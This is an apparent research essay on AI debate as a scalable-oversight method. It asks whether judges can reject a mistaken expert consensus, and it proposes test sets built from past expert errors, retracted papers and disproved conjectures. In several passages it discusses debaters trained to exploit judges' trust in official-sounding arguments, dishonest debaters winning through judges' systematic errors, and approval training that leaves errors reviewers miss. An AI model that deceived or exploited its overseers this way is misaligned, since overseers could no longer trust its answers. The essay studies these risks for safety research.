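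These participants scored 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also received AI-written advice on what to look up. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, so the overall score is almost no evidence of whether a person could catch an error. Ten people who worked without AI help averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

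Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant outscored both the assistant and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to be right. People may have beaten the assistant by answering what they knew and accepting its answers to the rest. This strategy works when the assistant is usually right and the person knows some of the answers it gets wrong, but it would fail on a question where both are wrong.

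Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may be biased by what they expect a model to say, even if nobody tells them its answer. Similarly, a judge in a debate about vaccines can usually guess which answer the health authorities support.

Before debates, Rahman and colleagues' judges agreed with the answer key on 63.2% of claims. If they had absorbed these answers from public health messages, they would start with the right answer on only 36.8% of claims where the messages were wrong. Even if debate's full 6.9-point gain came from better arguments and carried over to these claims, the judges would reject a mistaken consensus only 43.7% of the time. This rough estimate is probably too pessimistic for that study, because many of the claims were too obscure for people to have heard the official answer, but it would be more realistic for well-known claims.

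### How good does the judge have to be?

Even with equal sources and neutral debaters, the judge has to recognise the better case. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that makes strong judges better and severely biased judges worse. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have invented, check them for consistency and correct a bias once somebody points it out. A judge with severe confirmation bias accepts misleading sources and resists every explanation of why they are misleading, so the best way to win is to exploit the bias.

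This suggests that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it. Irving and Askell call the idea "only intuition". They warn that the outcome could be unclear across a wide range of ability, and that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent judges is more reliable than one judge if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. Irving and Askell mention this threshold in connection with groups of judges. The table applies the theorem to the model above, with judges who accept 70% of correct consensuses. When the consensus is correct, a majority of 25 such judges would be right 98% of the time.

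| Advantage of defending the consensus (*c*) | One judge rejects a mistaken consensus | Majority of 25 rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 60% | 85% |
| 10 points | 50% | 50% |
| 13 points | 44% | 27% |
| 15 points | 40% | 15% |

The same judges can be above the threshold on settled claims and below it on those the experts have wrong. In the last two rows, voting would raise the agreement score on settled claims from 70% to 98% while making the group more likely to repeat the experts' mistakes. Voting independently doesn't prevent this, because the judges share a tendency to favour the consensus. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 theoretical work on systematic judge errors that let dishonest debaters win, and on how diverse juries might reduce the risk. Diversity would help only if some jurors lacked the shared error. It would help less if those jurors gave in to the majority during discussion,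 as correct AI judges sometimes did in Carro and colleagues' panels.

The design of the debate can lower the threshold. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a weaker judge was easier to exploit. But when the solver could reply to the critic, training with the weaker judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the stronger judge and no reply. In one of Irving and Askell's informal debates between computer scientists, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions, which made such misunderstandings easier to catch.

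Irving and Askell also ask whether good judges in one subject are good judges in another. Expertise often doesn't transfer, but they think the ability to evaluate arguments might. If it does, success on settled claims would be better evidence of what a judge could do with an unfamiliar question. Researchers could test this by having one group of people judge debates about COVID-19, climate and law, and checking whether the same judges do best in each.

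### When people share the same error

Formal work on debate has focused on reducing how much human judgment debate needs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in these analyses an efficient algorithm acts as the verifier, and the rules ensure that a few human judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim. Relying on fewer judgments saves effort but makes each one more important.

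In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposed a way for debate to allow for systematic human error. In its model, a debate breaks a large question into smaller ones, and people answer some of these. Asking more than once can deal with random mistakes, but if people make the same mistake every time, the procedure has to reach the answer through different questions.

The model assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and her opponent, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule *R* that marks some questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate uses a person's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with anything he likes. His rule must satisfy

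Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive any set of human errors of size ε. Suppose she can show that smoking causes lung cancer from studies of smokers, from experiments on animals, or from the chemistry of smoke, and that the human judgments behind each of these make up 1% of μ. If ε is 2%, Bob can overturn two lines of evidence and Alice still wins with the third, but she would lose if she had only one.

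This rule could stop a debate from confirming a mistaken consensus, because Bob could replace the human judgments that support it. But if Alice argues for the correct, unpopular answer, Bob can interfere with her evidence too, so neither answer can probably be proved. That outcome is safer than endorsing the experts' mistake, but it doesn't correct the mistake. A study that makes the judge pick one of two answers would not record that neither was proved.

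The protection also depends on which questions μ describes. People may rarely be wrong about the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer a debate towards unusual questions that people get wrong. If a debate makes no question more than *k* times as common as in μ, the error rate in the debate can be as high as *k*ε. With ε at 1% and *k* at 50, people could be wrong half the time. An error rate measured in debates about settled claims has the same weakness, because a debate that challenges the consensus may depend on different human judgments.

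Another difficulty, raised by a reader in a comment on the post, is that the questions relevant to one topic are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to replace every human answer that matters to the debate. Alice could then lose even with a strong case. In another comment, a reader asks how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no independently known answer. One suggestion in reply is to compare ordinary human answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. This would reveal errors that extra effort can fix, but not mistakes the experts share.

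Other proposals leave this problem open. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a format meant to stop debaters from winning with arguments too tangled to check, and lists systematic errors in human input as a problem for future protocols. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that a system's error rate stays below a limit during use and that errors at this rate can't cause unacceptable harm. A low overall rate may not be enough if the errors cluster, because a system could be wrong about every question in a field that makes up 1% of its work and still be right 99% of the time.

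Training could make clustering worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems for human approval, the remaining errors tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch. The debaters in the studies of controversial claims followed instructions and had no training against those judges. A debater trained over many thousands of debates could learn that judges trust official-sounding arguments and make such arguments whether or not they were true. Irving and Askell therefore ask whether honesty is the *winning* strategy, which is a stricter test than whether honest debaters happen to win. Success with untrained debaters doesn't show that it is, even for settled claims.

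### Controls that existing studies could add

Researchers can estimate some of the advantages the consensus side has without finding any claims the experts have wrong. As a control, they can give both debaters the same sources, as Liu and colleagues did with their detective stories. A repeat of the COVID-19 study could have both debaters quote from one shared pool of sources. The researchers could also hide the names of journals and health agencies in some debates, so the judge would see what a source found but not who published it.

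If accuracy barely changed, better sources and respected names would explain little of debate's success. A large fall would be harder to interpret. Correct claims often have better sources because they are correct, so an equal pool may leave out evidence a judge should consider, in which case the fall would overestimate the unfair advantage. Hiding only the names is a cleaner test because the evidence stays the same.

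Researchers could also measure what the debaters believe before the debate by asking repeated and reworded questions, as Carro and colleagues did in 2025. The most useful claims would be those where the answer key is right and the model believes the wrong answer, because the correct debater would have to win without help from the model's beliefs. If judges still became more accurate on these claims, that would be good evidence that success carries over to claims the experts have wrong. Current models probably have very few false beliefs about COVID-19, so a study might need less familiar claims or an older model. It could also train a false belief into the debaters and check that they keep it when the question is reworded.

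A finer version would group the claims by how often the model gives the correct answer without a debate: nearly always, about half the time or rarely. The researchers would then compare debate's benefit across the groups. A similar benefit in all three would suggest that debate depends little on the model's initial answers. If the benefit shrank as correct initial answers became rarer, researchers shouldn't expect debate to help on claims where the model has learned the experts' mistake. Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern, so the researchers would also need to compare claims that judges found equally difficult at the start.

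The COVID-19 study is too small for this comparison. Splitting its 448 debates into three equal groups would leave about 150 in each, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points on each group's accuracy, which is as large as the whole benefit of debate. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 900 debates per group, and more if each judge judged several debates.

To help measure deference, researchers could ask each judge before the debate what they think most experts believe, separately from what they believe themselves. Some judges will get this wrong. A judge might think, for example, that most experts consider cloth masks as good as surgical ones. To choose the correct answer, that judge would have to go against what they wrongly take to be the consensus. If such judges usually followed the better argument, deference would be a smaller worry. The sources and the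 debaters' training would still favour the correct answer, so this control would have to be combined with the others.

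## Can past expert errors be used as test cases?

Many past expert errors are well documented, but nobody can list the claims that experts have wrong today. A debate study could use the past errors to measure the departure rate directly. It would present each dispute as it stood while the experts were still mistaken, then count how often the debate led the judge to the answer that later evidence established. No published debate study appears to have tried this.

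### Setting a debate in the past

For each claim, the researchers would take five steps:

1. Choose a date when most specialists accepted one answer and some informed people openly rejected it.
2. State the claim as people disputed it then, precisely enough for later evidence to settle it.
3. Collect the evidence available on that date and give all of it to both debaters, who may quote nothing else.
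4. Run the debate in front of a judge who doesn't know how the dispute ended, and ask for a probability before and after.
5. Score the judge against the answer that later evidence established.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because researchers who know the outcome will tend to notice the papers that turned out to be right. A fixed rule would help, such as including every document that the official guidance or the dissenters' published objections had cited by the chosen date. Some bias would remain, because what people keep depends on what they care about. Evans describes this in *Vintage Large Language Models* as "a shadow of the future on past data".

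*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) describes ChronoEvo, a medical benchmark that pairs old clinical recommendations with their revisions. In one condition, the model sees the old recommendation without the new evidence. Researchers could add a debate to that condition, although many models will have learned about the revision in training.

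### Airborne transmission of COVID-19

The World Health Organization denied in March 2020 that COVID-19 was airborne and later accepted that it was. Its statements have exact dates, so they are a convenient worked example.

*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts that WHO's Director-General called the COVID-19 virus airborne at a press conference on 11 February 2020, then withdrew the word. On 28 March, WHO published a fact-check headed "COVID-19 is NOT airborne", which said the droplets were too heavy to hang in the air.

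WHO's scientific brief the next day, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), was more careful. It defined airborne transmission as spread by particles that are generally under five micrometres wide, stay in the air for long periods and can infect people more than one metre away. WHO accepted that this might happen during certain hospital procedures, such as putting a patient on a ventilator. Otherwise, it held that the virus spread mainly through larger droplets and contact.

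WHO replaced the brief on 9 July and, according to The Washington Times (2020), acknowledged that the virus could spread through the air indoors. But the new brief still offered droplets and direct contact as possible explanations for outbreaks in crowded rooms. Advisory Board (2022) reports that WHO did not accept that aerosols, the fine particles that float in air, could transmit the virus until 20 October 2020, and then only as a concern in places such as crowded, badly ventilated rooms. The timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads* shows that WHO did not clearly state that the virus is airborne until December 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic.

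A debate could be set on 30 March 2020, the day after the brief. The question "Is COVID-19 airborne?" would be too vague, because people used the word in different ways and kept arguing about which route mattered most. A better claim follows WHO's definition: "Without special medical procedures, people indoors sometimes catch COVID-19 from virus that has travelled more than one metre through the air." WHO's fact-check implied that this was false, and later evidence showed it was true.

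The debater defending WHO's position could cite an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that reported no airborne transmission. The opponent could reply that people who stand close together also breathe the same air, so a record of close contact doesn't show which route the virus took. The first debater could cite air samples from hospital rooms that contained no trace of the virus. The opponent could cite a laboratory experiment in which the virus survived in airborne particles for three hours. WHO discounted that result because a powerful machine had produced the particles, but the use of a machine doesn't explain how the virus survived once it was in the air.

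All of this evidence appears in the March brief, so a judge could hear a serious case for either side without later research. The dissenting debater could also cite the history of influenza. Health Policy Watch's *WHO admits airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2 is occurring* quotes a critic, Milton, on how sceptics objected for years that nobody had grown influenza virus from air samples, until two research groups did.

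The debaters could not use the speech-droplet experiment by Stadnytskyi and colleagues, which came out in May. Repeating the debate with a file dated 8 July would add that experiment and much other evidence, and WHO's official position was still unchanged on that date. A judge who doubted the claim in March but accepted it on 8 July would still have been ahead of WHO.

WHO's position in March may not have been an expert consensus. WHO noted that guidelines in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed with it, but also that the American and European disease control centres recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. Medical Brief reports that a group of scientists organised by a researcher named Morawska emailed WHO about airborne spread on 1 April. The leading authority and many infection-control specialists denied airborne spread, but aerosol researchers were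 much less likely to do so. A study should therefore record how widely specialists agreed on each claim, for example by counting the guidelines on each side.

Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the error to the early twentieth century, when the American health official Charles Chapin persuaded his profession that diseases rarely spread through the air. The case is a useful test of debate because the specialists had learned the same mistaken assumption and already had the evidence against it.

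### Cases where the dissenters were wrong

If every claim in a study came from a list of famous expert errors, a judge could get a perfect score by always siding with the dissenter. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In their example, a traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. Choosing only claims that experts got wrong would also give away the answers, so the set needs disputes in which the consensus held up as well.

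Hydroxychloroquine is a good candidate for a test case. In March 2020, a French team reported that the drug cleared the COVID-19 virus faster in a study of 36 patients, and some doctors promoted it as a cure. By the start of June, large observational studies had found no benefit, and leading guidelines advised using the drug only in clinical trials. Days later, researchers running the British RECOVERY trial announced that the drug did not save lives. Within 28 days, 27.0% of hospital patients given the drug had died, compared with 25.0% of those given only usual care.

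The file's date determines how hard this control is. After the trial, almost any judge could see that the drug didn't help, which would make the case much easier than airborne transmission in March. A file dated 1 June is a closer match, though the consensus against the drug was less firm then.

That file would also have to include a paper in *The Lancet* that linked the drug to higher death rates. The journal retracted it on 4 June, after its authors could not vouch for the data, from a company called Surgisphere. Leaving the paper out would rely on hindsight, but including it gives the correct side worthless evidence. Researchers could run the debate with and without the paper to see how much it affects the result.

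Controls should also resemble the overturned claims in tone and in the standing of the dissenters. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren correctly argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, against the view that stress and acid were to blame. In the same decade, Peter Duesberg, a respected virologist, wrongly argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. A judge who sees only the claims and the dissenters' credentials would struggle to tell these cases apart, so a correct verdict on both would be a better indication of how the judge weighed the evidence.

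Medicine could supply many such items. Besides the practices that trials reversed or confirmed, *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) provides a collection based on Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question. The conclusion changed on 512 of the 1,535 questions followed over time, and the other 1,023 could serve as controls. Some changes probably went from "not enough evidence" to a definite answer, so researchers would have to pick out the cases where reviewers were wrong at first.

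### Why one score isn't enough

With 50 overturned claims and 50 upheld ones, a judge who always follows the consensus and a judge who always rejects it both score 50%. A judge who accepts 85% of the sound consensuses and rejects 45% of the unsound ones scores 65%, since

(50 × 0.85 + 50 × 0.45) / 100 = 0.65.

That is better than either simple rule, but other judges with very different habits would get the same score. The last column of the table shows how each judge would do in a field where the experts are right 95% of the time.

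| Judge | Accepts sound consensus (*r*) | Rejects unsound consensus (*w*) | Score on the balanced set | Accuracy when experts are 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Always rejects | 0% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Cautious | 85% | 45% | 65% | 83% |
| Even-handed | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Contrarian | 45% | 85% | 65% | 47% |

If a study published only the 65%, readers couldn't tell a fairly reliable judge from one who is wrong more often than not. With both rates, they can calculate the judge's accuracy for any field whose error rate they can estimate.

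The cautious judge is still less accurate in such a field than someone who repeats the experts. It rejects unsound consensuses three times as often as sound ones, so it beats the experts only where they are right less than 75% of the time. But its verdicts could help specialists with limited time decide which claims to review first. Out of 1,000 claims, the experts would be wrong on 50, and the judge would reject about 22 of those and 142 of the other 950. So a rejected claim would have about a 14% chance of being an expert error, compared with 5% for a claim picked at random.

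Fifty claims of each kind are enough to show that a judge can tell unsound consensuses from sound ones, but not to measure the rates precisely. The 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points on the cautious judge's departure rate and 10 on the acceptance rate. This judge rejects unsound consensuses 30 points more often than sound ones, and the margin on that gap would be about 17 points. Comparing debate with consultancy would take more claims, because the two protocols might realistically differ by only 10 or 15 points.

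### Judges who know how the dispute ended

Nearly everyone now knows that COVID-19 spreads through the air, so the worked example would be a poor test for human judges. Obscure medical disputes are better. Few people outside medicine have heard, for example, that vertebroplasty worked no better than a sham procedure. Researchers could also replace the names of drugs and diseases with invented ones and ask the judges afterwards whether they recognised the case.

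The outcomes of past disputes are harder to hide from AI judges. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists stated training cutoffs between mid-2024 and early 2025 for five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their training data therefore covers how almost every famous scientific dispute ended. Hindsight leakage, the effect of this knowledge on the test, would raise both *r* and *w* even if the debate contributed nothing.

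Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had been resolved before any of the models' training ended, and others afterwards. The instruction should have made the models do equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap. Models trained for long reasoning had a larger remaining gap than the others, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no visible reference to later events.

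Better prompts help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that made models restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it. On a test that asked whether named historical events had ever happened, the success rate of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 rose from 72.0% to 89.5%. On questions where the later event mattered only indirectly, GPT-4o improved from 50.5% to 66.4%. These questions are closer to a scientific dispute. A failure rate of one in three is far too high for a test of whether a judge can find the answer unaided. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step reduced its success to 25.1%, which is a bad sign for debate because debate also consists of long reasoning.

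Documents can leak the answer too. A surviving copy of WHO's March brief has a notice at the top saying that a new version appeared on 9 July "based on updated scientific evidence", which would give a judge good reason to doubt the original. Search engines can also leak the answer. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic. Researchers should therefore use a fixed set of archived documents and remove later notes by hand.

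It matters less if the *debaters* know how the case turned out. Debate is meant for AI systems that know more than the experts, and a debater with hindsight is a reasonable stand-in for one. The study would then measure whether a judge who doesn't know the answer can recognise it when a debater who does know it argues from the old evidence. The most practical version today would use current models as debaters and people unfamiliar with the case as judges.

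This version would be too favourable to debate because the debaters have hindsight. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models argued better for what they believed. A debater with hindsight would have that advantage when arguing for the truth, but a system trained during the dispute might well have shared the experts' mistake. The test would therefore probably overestimate the departure rate for AI systems that have learned the consensus. If judges rarely rejected a mistaken consensus even when debaters had hindsight, that would be strong evidence against relying on debate to correct the experts.

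### Models trained only on older text

Language models that have never read how the experts' error was corrected would avoid this problem, and several research groups now build them. The table compares some of these models with Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, on difficult school science questions. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Science questions correct |
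|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | 32.4–34.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 51.6% |

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, mostly from digitised library books. The paper reports the model's score alongside those of talkie and Qwen3-4B. The DatedGPT figures come from *DatedGPT* (2026), in which Yan, Tang and colleagues trained a separate model for each year, including pre-pandemic versions that would suit the airborne case. But the DatedGPT models they list scored 23% to 24% on MMLU, the collection of four-option exam questions used in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, which is about what guessing would achieve.

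These models could not hold a useful debate about virology. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, and GPT-4 was far more capable than any of these dated models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that talkie can write correct programs after seeing a few examples, but only one-line programs or small changes to those examples. After they trained it to hold conversations, an AI judge rated its instruction-following 3.4 out of 5 on average.

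An early cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned nothing about later events. Talkie's training text was supposed to end in 1930, but the model learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, probably because some later text got past the filter. Modern models can leak more later information when they are used in training, as Claude was for talkie. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by building every answer in TypewriterLM's conversation training from the words of pre-1913 documents.

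Progress has been quick, though. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes dated models with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, which come close to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in language comprehension and common sense. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned a successor to talkie at the level of GPT-3, and estimated that enough historical text exists for one at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That would still be weaker than GPT-4. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) mentions commercial dated models for finance with more than 500 billion parameters, sold by PiT-Inference. A model of that size might be able to debate, but the description of the company's product gives no evidence of how well it argues.

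Cost is the main obstacle to building a model that is as capable as today's but trained only on text up to a past date. Evans estimates that training a leading model costs more than $200 million. He suggests training one model up to the chosen date, saving a copy, and then training the original on newer text, so that the saved copy costs little extra. He also proposes testing a model whose knowledge ends in 2019 on the first year of the pandemic. He is interested in forecasting, but the same model could judge the debate over airborne transmission after reading only the file from March 2020.

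Until then, researchers could use a dated model in small supporting roles. The training text of talkie, for instance, ends at a time when most geologists still rejected continental drift. Researchers could measure the probability it assigns to each answer before and after it is given the arguments of the 1920s. Its limited ability would make a failure hard to interpret, but any shift towards the right answer would be unlikely to come from hindsight, provided the researchers first checked that it had not learned about plate tectonics.

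### When the experts made a reasonable bet

A consensus can be wrong even though it was the best conclusion from the evidence at the time. In such a case, siding with the experts is not a mistake in reasoning, and a judge who sides with the dissenters may just have been lucky.

Specialists still disagree about how well WHO handled the question of airborne spread. Medical Brief quotes Mitchell Schwaber, an infectious-disease physician and adviser to WHO, as saying he doesn't think "anybody dropped the ball". *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* disagrees with the scientists who rejected airborne spread but defends their sincerity. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, by contrast, cites several investigators who found that good evidence of spread in badly ventilated rooms existed very early. They think people overlooked it because scientific disciplines weigh evidence differently.

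The best reply is to ask judges for probabilities. Suppose that in each of ten disputes the evidence justifies a 30% chance that the dissenters are right, and they turn out to be right in three. A judge who says 30% every time gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A judge who says 1% every time gets 0.29, and one who says 99% gets 0.69. The first judge sides with the experts in all ten disputes but still gets the best score, because 30% was the probability the evidence justified.

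WHO's fact-check of 28 March was categorical, but its brief the next day described some findings as initial and called for further studies. Sandman (2022), who writes about risk communication, criticises the fact-check for leaving no room for uncertainty. A judge who put the chance of airborne spread at 35% in March would have been much closer to the truth than the fact-check, but a yes-or-no score would treat them as equally wrong.

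Probabilities from a balanced set need converting before anyone applies them elsewhere. Half the consensuses in the set are wrong, and judges who know this should start at 50%. If *q* is the share of consensuses that are right in real use, then

odds of an error in real use = odds in the test × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

If half the test cases are expert errors, a judge who gives a 75% chance of error has evidence favoring error by 3 to 1. Where experts are right 95% of the time, the same evidence supports only about a 14% chance of error.

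Researchers could also divide the overturned claims into those where experts overlooked existing evidence and those where the decisive evidence came later. In the second group, a low departure rate may only show that nobody could have known the claim was wrong. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that leading models forecast scientific results poorly even when they have the relevant earlier knowledge, so even very capable debaters might not help much with these claims. Comparing the verdict from each debate with that of a judge who reads the same file without a debate would separate the effect of the debate from the difficulty of the question.

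### Why trust the later answer?

The new answer key is also a consensus and could be wrong, but the specialists who formed it usually had all the old evidence and much more. The best test cases are those where new evidence resolved an objection the earlier experts had put in writing. In March 2020, WHO pointed out that genetic traces in air samples do not prove that live virus is present. That summer, researchers in Florida grew live virus from the air of a hospital room, collected up to 4.8 metres from the patients, where none of the medical procedures WHO had listed as exceptions were being performed.

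A study could include an overturned expert claim only if later evidence answered the main objection to the dissenters, and an upheld claim only if the dissenters' view had failed a strong test, as happened with hydroxychloroquine in the RECOVERY trial. A change in expert opinion without new evidence or a new argument would not count, since it might only reflect fashion. Where proofs or replications exist, they would provide a more reliable answer key.

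A few remaining errors in the key would do little harm. Suppose the original consensus was right on 4% of the claims that the key lists as overturned. The cautious judge from the table would reject the consensus on 45% of the claims where it was wrong and 15% of those where it was right, so the measured departure rate would be 43.8% instead of 45%.

A more serious limitation is that a study can include only errors that somebody eventually discovered, and those may have been easier to discover than the ones experts still make. If so, a departure rate of 45% on past errors would overstate the rate for present ones. The airborne error may have been one of the easier ones, since dissenters were already contacting WHO within days of the fact-check. Researchers could check by comparing errors that lasted a few months with errors that lasted decades. If judges caught far fewer of the long-lasting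 ones, they would probably catch even fewer of those nobody has noticed.

### Retracted papers and errors missed by reviewers

Mistakes in individual papers are far more common than overturned consensuses. In a debate about a paper, one debater would defend its main result and the other would argue that an error invalidates it. The judge could check the disputed step in the text, so there would be less doubt about whether a fair reader could have caught the mistake.

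*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) provides a collection of 1,225 papers that their authors withdrew from the preprint server arXiv with a clear statement of the error. The researchers left out cases where the problem was unlikely to be visible in the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. A debate study would need the same exclusion, which would rule out the retracted *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine because its problem lay in records that readers could not see.

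Withdrawn preprints are a weak substitute for a mistaken consensus. *FLAWS* (2025) points out that many never went through peer review, and that they may contain errors besides the one that led to withdrawal. In most cases, one team made a mistake and later noticed it, so the judge would not have to disagree with a field's consensus.

Errors in published papers are a closer match, because at least a few specialists had read the work and approved it. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI system to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning venues. Human experts checked 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 83.2% of them. The confirmed mistakes could serve as test items if the judge were told that the paper had passed review, which would give the judge a reason to defer. Another option is to plant errors in sound papers, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does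 with an automated method that also grades how serious each error is. Planted errors are known for certain to be errors, but they may be easier to spot than mistakes that researchers made without noticing.

Sound papers are essential controls here too. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three models whether published articles contained clear errors. All three answered yes for most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, answered yes for almost all of them. Some of the reported errors were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and others did not exist. Gemma would therefore have scored close to 100% on a test made up only of flawed papers.

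## Which questions have answers that do not depend on expert opinion?

A proof, a repeated experiment or an event can settle a question regardless of what specialists expected. If researchers record those expectations beforehand, they can find the cases where a large majority was wrong and run debates on them. They can also create such cases by giving misleading evidence to a panel of experts or AI models.

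### Conjectures and computer-checked proofs

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed but no one has yet proved. When someone writes a proof or counterexample in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step against the rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on whether specialists find the argument convincing.

The unit distance conjecture is the clearest recent case of a mistaken majority. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A rescaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*, which grows barely faster than *n* because the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement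 has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. A public repository, *Erdos90*, contains a Lean proof of the counterexample.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, write that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who contributed, recalls thinking it was unlikely to be false and thinks this was the common view. These are recollections written after the disproof, but Erdős had stated his belief in the conjecture in print and in lectures for decades, and Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove it.

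A poll taken before a problem is solved would be better evidence. William Gasarch has polled researchers three times on P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The share who expected the answer to be no rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019, when it was 99% among specialists. Somebody could run a similar poll on the open problems in Bloom's online catalogue of Erdős's questions and wait for AI systems to settle them.

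Two other famous conjectures fell in 2026, but neither is a case of mistaken consensus.

| Conjecture | Disproved | What specialists had expected |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | May 2026 | Mostly that it was true |
| Jacobian, three or more variables | July 2026 | Probably divided |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré | December 2026 | Leaned towards false |

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. Specialists had leaned toward thinking it false because mathematicians already knew of many other four-dimensional spaces with more than one smooth version. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, so it belongs among the controls, where the judge should side with the majority.

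The Jacobian determinant of a function built from polynomials shows whether the function can be reversed near a given point. The Jacobian conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function reverses the original everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three variables. It sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no function can reverse it. Anyone can check this with school arithmetic, though checking the determinant takes longer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

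The evidence about earlier opinion is thin here. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post about the counterexample, reports that mathematicians were divided, but its source is an answer from Claude. That answer also contained a firm claim that nobody had found a counterexample, which is useful for a debate study because it suggests the model did not know of the result. The stated training cutoffs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fall before all three disproofs, so these models could debate the conjectures without knowing they had been disproved, provided they had no internet access.

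### A debate about the unit distance conjecture

Suppose two such models debate the unit distance conjecture as it stood on 1 May 2026. The debater defending it can say that nobody had improved on the grid in 80 years, and can cite a result by Alon, Bucić and Sauermann that the conjecture holds, in a sense, for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Gowers describes another argument that had persuaded him. The conjecture implies a related one about the number of distinct distances, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had largely proved, so a proof of the unit distance conjecture seemed likely to follow.

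The opponent can reply that a true consequence doesn't make the original statement true, and that 80 years without a better construction are weak evidence if hardly anyone was looking for one. The grid also comes from the simplest of a family of number systems, the Gaussian integers *a* + *bi*, and the others were a natural place to look. These arguments don't disprove the conjecture, but a sensible judge might raise the probability that it is false from 5% to 20% or 30%, which is why judges in the study should give probabilities.

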